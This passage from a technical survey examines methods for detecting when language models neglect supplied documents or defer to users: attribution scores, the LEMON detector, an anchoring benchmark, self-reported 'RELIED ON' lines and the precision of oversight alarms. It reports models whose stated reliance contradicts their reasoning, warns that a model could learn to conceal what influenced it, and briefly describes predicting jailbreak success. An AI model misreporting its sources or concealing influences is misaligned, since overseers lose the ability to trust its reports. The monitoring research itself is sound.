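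*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaced both scores. Its context score measures how much the next-token probabilities change when random documents replace the real ones, so it is a kind of removal effect. Its memory score measures how late in the network the model's final choice becomes probable, on the theory that a late choice draws more on stored knowledge. The method reached an AUROC above 0.9 on HalluRAG, a benchmark of hallucinations in retrieval-augmented answers, and beat earlier methods of this type by up to 13 percent.

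Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure what they are supposed to, which they say earlier work had not done. They made four predictions, including that the context score should be higher with retrieved documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. All four held in all four models, with p-values below 0.001. But the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences would be statistically significant. If the tokens were evenly divided between the two groups, the difference between summaries and answers was only about 0.05 standard deviations in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Retrieved documents made a larger difference, about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

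LUMINA also shares two weaknesses with other removal methods. It leaves in place the part of the answer already generated, and it can miss the influence of a document that agrees with the model's memory. Neither LUMINA nor ReDeEP has a score for the model's own earlier text, so if the model copied "30 days" from its first reply into a later one, both methods would have to count the copy as context, memory or neither.

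*InterpDetect* (2025) adapts ReDeEP's two scores to make them more practical in deployed systems. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) finds that SAPLMA does as well as ReDeEP on RAGTruth, but that such detectors don't carry over to new kinds of data. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested detectors on answers where the context agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or was missing. Without any context, all the detectors did much worse, and the best AUROC was 0.72. An overseer therefore can't assume that a detector tuned on document-based answers will recognise a false answer from memory.

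### New information that reverses the answer

To test any of these scores, researchers need cases where they know that a piece of evidence should have changed the answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) is a benchmark of such cases for defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until new information defeats it. A conversation might begin with the rule that tools are generally made of titanium and the fact that a certain object is a tool. Each later message adds one fact, such as that the object is an exception. After each message, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the conclusion holds, and a program works out the correct answer from the rules. The objects have invented names, so the model can't have learned the answers in training.

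The benchmark has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. Some conversations use general rules with exceptions, and others use categories that inherit properties from broader ones. The anchoring rate is the percentage of cases in which the model finished on its first prediction and was wrong, counting only cases where the correct answer changed between the start and the end. The last two columns cover messages that should have weakened a conclusion the model had just accepted. They show how often the model's new answer was correct, and how often, when asked separately, it recognised that the message weakened the conclusion.

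| Model | Anchoring, general rules | Anchoring, inheritance | Correct new answer, general rules | Recognised the weakening, general rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% | 31% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% | 4% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% | 15% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 3% | 0.4% | 87% | 71% |
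| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 95% |

Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering nearly eliminated its anchoring. GPT-5-mini almost never ended on a wrong first prediction, yet it gave the wrong answer after four-fifths of the weakening messages. It may have corrected itself later in the conversation. It may also have said "unknown" when the correct answer was "no", which would count as an error but not as anchoring.

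GPT-5-mini recognised 95 percent of the weakening messages, which suggests that it had read the evidence and failed to act on it. But asking a model about the evidence is a fragile test of this, because its answer may depend on what it has just been asked. The question about the conclusion normally came first, and when Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for some of the other models, Gemma-4-31B's recognition rate fell from 97 to 26 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 80 to 41 percent.

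A low anchoring rate isn't enough to show that a model uses evidence well, since a model that changed its answer after every message would also score low. The benchmark includes irrelevant messages that reveal this behavior. In the easier conversations about branching categories, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36 percent of the irrelevant messages, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after less than 1 percent.

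The study measures behaviour, not attribution, but its conversations could supply labels for testing a split. Most of the models have public weights, so researchers could compute attention ratios, removal effects or ReDeEP's scores for each new message and check whether they are lower when the model wrongly keeps its answer. The conversations also cover some of the other reasons a message might score low. In some, a less reliable expert contradicts a more reliable one, and the model should reject the claim. In others, the less reliable expert repeats what the more reliable one has already established, so the message is redundant. A score that is equally low for these messages and for exceptions that the model missed can't identify ignored evidence.

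## How well the signals serve oversight

Suppose a company that runs a chat service for tenants wants an alarm for answers that rely too little on the user's documents. The simplest alarm computes a context share for every answer and flags those with a low share. It depends on four assumptions, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| Premise | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The score reflects real influence on the answer | Delete or change high-scoring text and check that the answer responds as the score predicts |
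| The fault changes the score | Compare labelled faulty and sound answers, and check that a reader of the text alone does worse |
| Harmless cases don't change the score in the same way | Include sound answers that resemble the faulty ones, such as agreement with a user who is right |
| The other premises hold for new tasks and models | Test on data and models that played no part in building the detector |

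Researchers have most thoroughly tested whether the signals track what influences the answer. ContextCite and AT2 predict the effects of deletions well, and several other methods find tokens whose removal affects the answer. But these tests mostly support using the signals to rank passages, not to measure how much of the answer rests on the context. Tokengeist's provenance labels can't validate that measurement either, because they record where a reader could find the information, not what the model used.

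The scores detect some faults more reliably than others. A low source share identified translations fully detached from their source almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987. For sycophancy, the Authority Share Index of Nguyen and colleagues worked in every layout for some models but in only half the layouts for others. The little evidence on lock-in suggests that the scores do not detect it, since the attention an earlier reply received did not show whether removing that reply would help.

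A detector can also score well on labelled data by relying on the wording of the answers, without measuring anything about the context. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on HaluBench, a set of supported and unsupported answers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 without seeing the question or the document, and the researchers filtered the set before using it.

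Researchers have studied harmless cases the least. A correct answer of "60 days" that the model gives from memory, or by repeating a correct earlier reply, may have the same low context share as an answer that ignores the contract. Tests of the sycophancy index have also used only experts who were wrong.

### Models the detector has not seen

Lookback Lens learns a separate coefficient for every attention head, and *LEMON* shows why such a detector fails on another model. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each have 1,024 heads. In one example, both wrote that a restaurant was open from Monday to Sunday when its record listed no Monday hours. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions in the two models had a correlation of 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated words shared by the two models, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. A coefficient learned for a head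 in one model is therefore applied to a head that behaves differently in the other.

LEMON, the paper's own detector, gives the same output however the attention heads within a layer are ordered. It turns the attention weights into a network of connected tokens, merges the whole prompt into a single node, and adds the probability that the model gave each token it wrote. It learns which patterns accompany hallucinations and can score each stretch of eight tokens while the model is still writing. The researchers used six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training on five and testing on the sixth, and repeated this until each model had been the test model. The table gives the averages over RAGTruth's three tasks.

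| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| LEMON, better of two versions | 0.694 |
| Token probability alone | 0.598 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Hidden states | 0.514 |

Lookback ratios did little better than guessing here, but they carried information about the unseen models. When the researchers fitted a lookback detector to labelled examples from the monitored model, it scored within 0.022 of LEMON with ten examples and about matched it with more. An operator who can label answers from her own model may therefore do nearly as well with the simpler method.

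Labeling errors may have lowered LEMON's scores. Human annotators marked the hallucinations of three of the models, and Qwen2.5-32B marked those of the other three. The researchers checked 90 of Qwen's results and found that it had often flagged statements the source supported. LEMON averaged 0.730 on the models with human labels and 0.658 on the others, although hallucinations in the second group may also have been harder to detect.

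A further test used ten other sets of answers, in which models answered general questions from memory, without a document. LEMON scored 0.677 and token probability 0.538. This is good evidence that LEMON transfers, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of reliance on context. These models had no document to neglect, so LEMON must also reflect something broader, such as uncertainty.

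LEMON can also predict whether jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful help, will work. The researchers added one fixed string of characters to 3,000 harmful requests and used LEMON to predict from the prompt alone whether a model would comply. The better version of LEMON scored 0.650, compared with 0.585 for a simpler measure based on how much attention the end of the prompt gave to the system instructions. *LEMON* mentions sycophancy as another kind of misbehaviour but doesn't test for it or for lock-in.

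### Asking the model what it relied on

An overseer could skip the internal signals and ask the model. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, had models end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", which was to name any supplied information the answer depended on or say "none". They checked these lines with a removal test:

1. The model answers with the information present, for example a user's remark that he thinks the answer is X.
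2. It answers the bare question four more times.
3. If the original answer was X and at most one of the four others is, the remark was influential.
4. If the original answer was not X, or at least three of the others are X, the remark was non-influential. Cases with exactly two matches get no label.

A model makes an omission when it fails to name influential information, and a false attribution when it names information that made no difference. Balanced accuracy is

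1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

so a model that always credits the user scores 0.5, as does one that never does. The test includes the harmless case missing from the sycophancy index, in which the model agrees with the user but would have given the same answer anyway.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The table shows scores for some of these models and for two small open models before and after training.

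| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

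The training method, called CREDIT, needs no human labels. It rewrites only the last line of each of the model's own responses to match the result of the removal test, then trains the model on the corrected responses. On a smaller test of 105 questions, it raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The location of the correction mattered, because when Zhou and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final line.

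A simple rule achieves much of the overall score by attributing the answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match. It scored 0.94 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions, because a model seldom arrives at the same wrong answer independently. On correct suggestions, it scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, while their trained statements scored 0.72 to 0.83. The statements are therefore most useful when an overseer can't tell from the answer whether the model relied on the suggestion. For example, a tenant who says "I think it's 60 days" and gets "60 days" back would learn from the statement whether the model had simply accepted her figure.

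The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and another AI's answers. It also raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on two kinds of context it did not cover, from 0.51 to 0.75 for a tag marking an answer as verified and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed expertise. Balanced accuracy barely changed for notes in the system prompt (0.62 before, 0.63 after). Training on user suggestions alone lowered accuracy on tool results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nothing.

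### Self-report compared with attribution

The trained statements are still wrong in about one case in six. In one example, the prompt asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated and included a tag giving the answer as Fidel Castro. Qwen3-8B had named Leon Trotsky all four times without the tag. With the tag, its reasoning ended by attributing its answer to the tag, but the final line, which the user would see, read "none". Among responses with a draft of that line in the reasoning, the final line contradicted the draft in 26 percent after training, up from 2 percent before.

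Zhou and colleagues found that, on answers that adopted the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted the suggestion's influence with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement adds information. They do not claim that the model can look into its own workings, and a model could partly predict this influence by learning which questions it tends to find hard.

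Re-running the model is more accurate where possible. A single extra answer without the suggestion reproduced the label with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to set the label. Each additional piece of information to be tested requires more runs, and an analyst can't always remove a tool result from the middle of an agent's work without changing the task. A self-report takes a single run and reaches the user along with the answer. But it comes from the model being checked, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could learn from the same labels to conceal what influenced it.

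Attribution scores can point to a particular clause and show that it opposed the answer, while a line naming the source does neither. There is no direct evidence on which is more accurate, because Zhou and colleagues compared CREDIT with prompting, other training and re-running, but not with attention or gradient scores on the same answers. Their test also covers only supplied information, so it leaves lock-in untested. If the tenant's second "30 days" came from the model's first reply, "RELIED ON: none" would be a permissible answer under instructions that cover only information others provided.

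Even an accurate statement can mislead. If the model would have answered 60 days without the contract, the removal test labels the contract non-influential, and the correct line is "none". The tenant might conclude that the model had not read her contract, when it may have read the notice clause and confirmed its answer there. A more useful report would state separately whether the contract supports the answer.

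### When faults are rare

An alarm's sensitivity is the fraction of faulty answers it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of sound answers it leaves alone. Suppose the tenants' service has an alarm with 80 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity, and 2 percent of its answers are faulty. Of 10,000 answers, 200 are faulty and the alarm flags 160 of them. It also flags 15 percent of the 9,800 sound answers, or 1,470. The precision is

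160 / (160 + 1,470) = 9.8 percent

so about nine flags in ten are false. This is a good detector by the standards of the field. If the scores of faulty and sound answers follow normal curves with equal spread, these figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91. To make half its flags correct at the same sensitivity, the alarm would need a specificity of 98.4 percent.

Real rates can be lower or higher than 2 percent. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a wrong suggestion swayed frontier models on 0.6 to 5.9 percent of trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 percent of questions about misconceptions. The same alarm would have the following precision at some of these rates.

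| Faulty answers | Correct flags |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 5.9% | 25% |
| 11.8% | 42% |

Ordinary traffic would probably fall near the top of the table, because every prompt used to measure those rates contained a wrong suggestion and most users' messages do not.

When errors are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC compares one faulty case with one sound case at a time, however many more sound cases there are. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. Such tokens made up 2.4 percent of the test text from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A simple network that read the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.90. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all levels of sensitivity, was only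 0.33, compared with 0.024 for guessing. At the threshold the researchers used, the network found 39 percent of these tokens, and 32 percent of its flags were correct.

### What an overseer can see

Which methods are possible depends on the overseer's access to the model.

| Access | What she can do |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Compute attention shares, gradients and removal effects, or run a detector such as LEMON |
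| Probabilities for a text she chooses | Measure removal effects with the answer fixed |
| Only the ability to send new requests | Re-run the model with changed evidence, or ask what it relied on |
| Only a finished transcript | Read any self-report in it, or have another model analyse the text |

The developer has the first kind of access, and the computation and memory required need not be an obstacle. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table of attention weights, which for one layer can take about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. Volodichev and colleagues wrote code that computes summary statistics without storing the table. Collecting the statistics used by five published detectors this way slowed Qwen3-8B's processing of an input text by 16 percent at 2,000 tokens and by 1.4 percent at 35,000.

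Hidden reasoning is a harder limit for outsiders because a score computed from the visible answer leaves out the text that would often receive most of the credit. Re-running the model after a change still measures the change's total effect, but an outsider can't tell whether the friend's "90 days" affected the answer directly or through the model's reasoning.

For closed models, Volodichev and colleagues had small Qwen3 models read the document, the question and another model's finished answer. They then applied a logistic regression to the reader's internal signals to predict whether the document supported the answer. The table gives F1 for the largest reader (8 billion parameters) on three sets of answers. The last row shows the best of nine models of 4 to 9 billion parameters that the researchers asked directly whether the document supported the answer.

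| Method | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench, filtered | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.557 | 0.742 | 0.670 |
| Attention that tokens receive, all heads | 0.592 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Both | 0.594 | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Best model asked for a verdict | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.655 |

Adding some kind of attention feature significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of reader and data, and never significantly lowered it. The comparison with direct verdicts is weak evidence about larger judges, because the judge had 9 billion parameters and a current frontier model might do much better. The most useful attention feature recorded how much attention the most attended tokens received, wherever they were in the text, so it wasn't a context share.

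An outside model's attention can show that an answer looks unsupported, but not what influenced the model that wrote it. According to Gupta and Buscaldi, an outside model, even a smaller one, can find the start of a hallucination at least as well as the model that produced it. This is encouraging for detection, and it suggests that much of the usable signal is in the text rather than in a record of how the writing model used its context.

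Most evidence about internal scores comes from small models. The largest model that LEMON monitored has 13 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues trained models with 7 to 14 billion. The results may not hold for larger models. For example, the influence of a wrong final line nearly disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. Tests that only change the input and compare answers have been run on frontier models, so the evidence about the faults is more current than the evidence about the scores meant to detect them.

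Attention shares change with answer length, so the operator would also need separate thresholds for short and long answers. She would have to set them using her own traffic, because published accuracy figures come from benchmarks. Even the test that *LEMON* describes as "in the wild" used public question sets and models released by 2025, with no live users.

### Triage, debugging and proof of fault

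Low precision is tolerable in triage, where an alarm only determines which answers get a closer look. Checking all 10,000 answers from the tenants' service with four re-runs each would take 40,000 runs, while checking only the 1,630 flagged ones would take 6,520. However, the 40 faulty answers that the alarm missed would go unchecked. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers would help the company estimate how many faulty ones the alarm misses.

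An alarm can also stop an answer while the model is writing it. In one question-answering test with Llama-2-13B, the program stopped each answer when LEMON judged a hallucination likely. At a setting that kept 90 percent of the text, the hallucination rate fell by more than 43 percent, and 73 percent of the answers were complete. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. A tenant may prefer a short answer to a false one, but an answer that stops before the requirement to give notice in writing could also harm her.

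Debugging begins with a known fault, so the fault's rarity no longer matters. The developer needs a ranking of likely causes, and a score can be useful for this even if its total share is meaningless. If the payment clause and the first reply rank highest for "30 days", she can edit each and rerun the conversation. She should compare the results with unedited replays, as in Turn Surgery.

Proving fault requires much more, especially if the finding could delay a model's release or settle a complaint. An analyst would have to show that the answer depends on the wrong text across repeated runs, and that the evidence warranted a different answer. In the tenant's case, the analyst would have to edit the notice clause and the first reply, as in the test for lock-in, and rule out any amendment or schedule that justifies 30 days.
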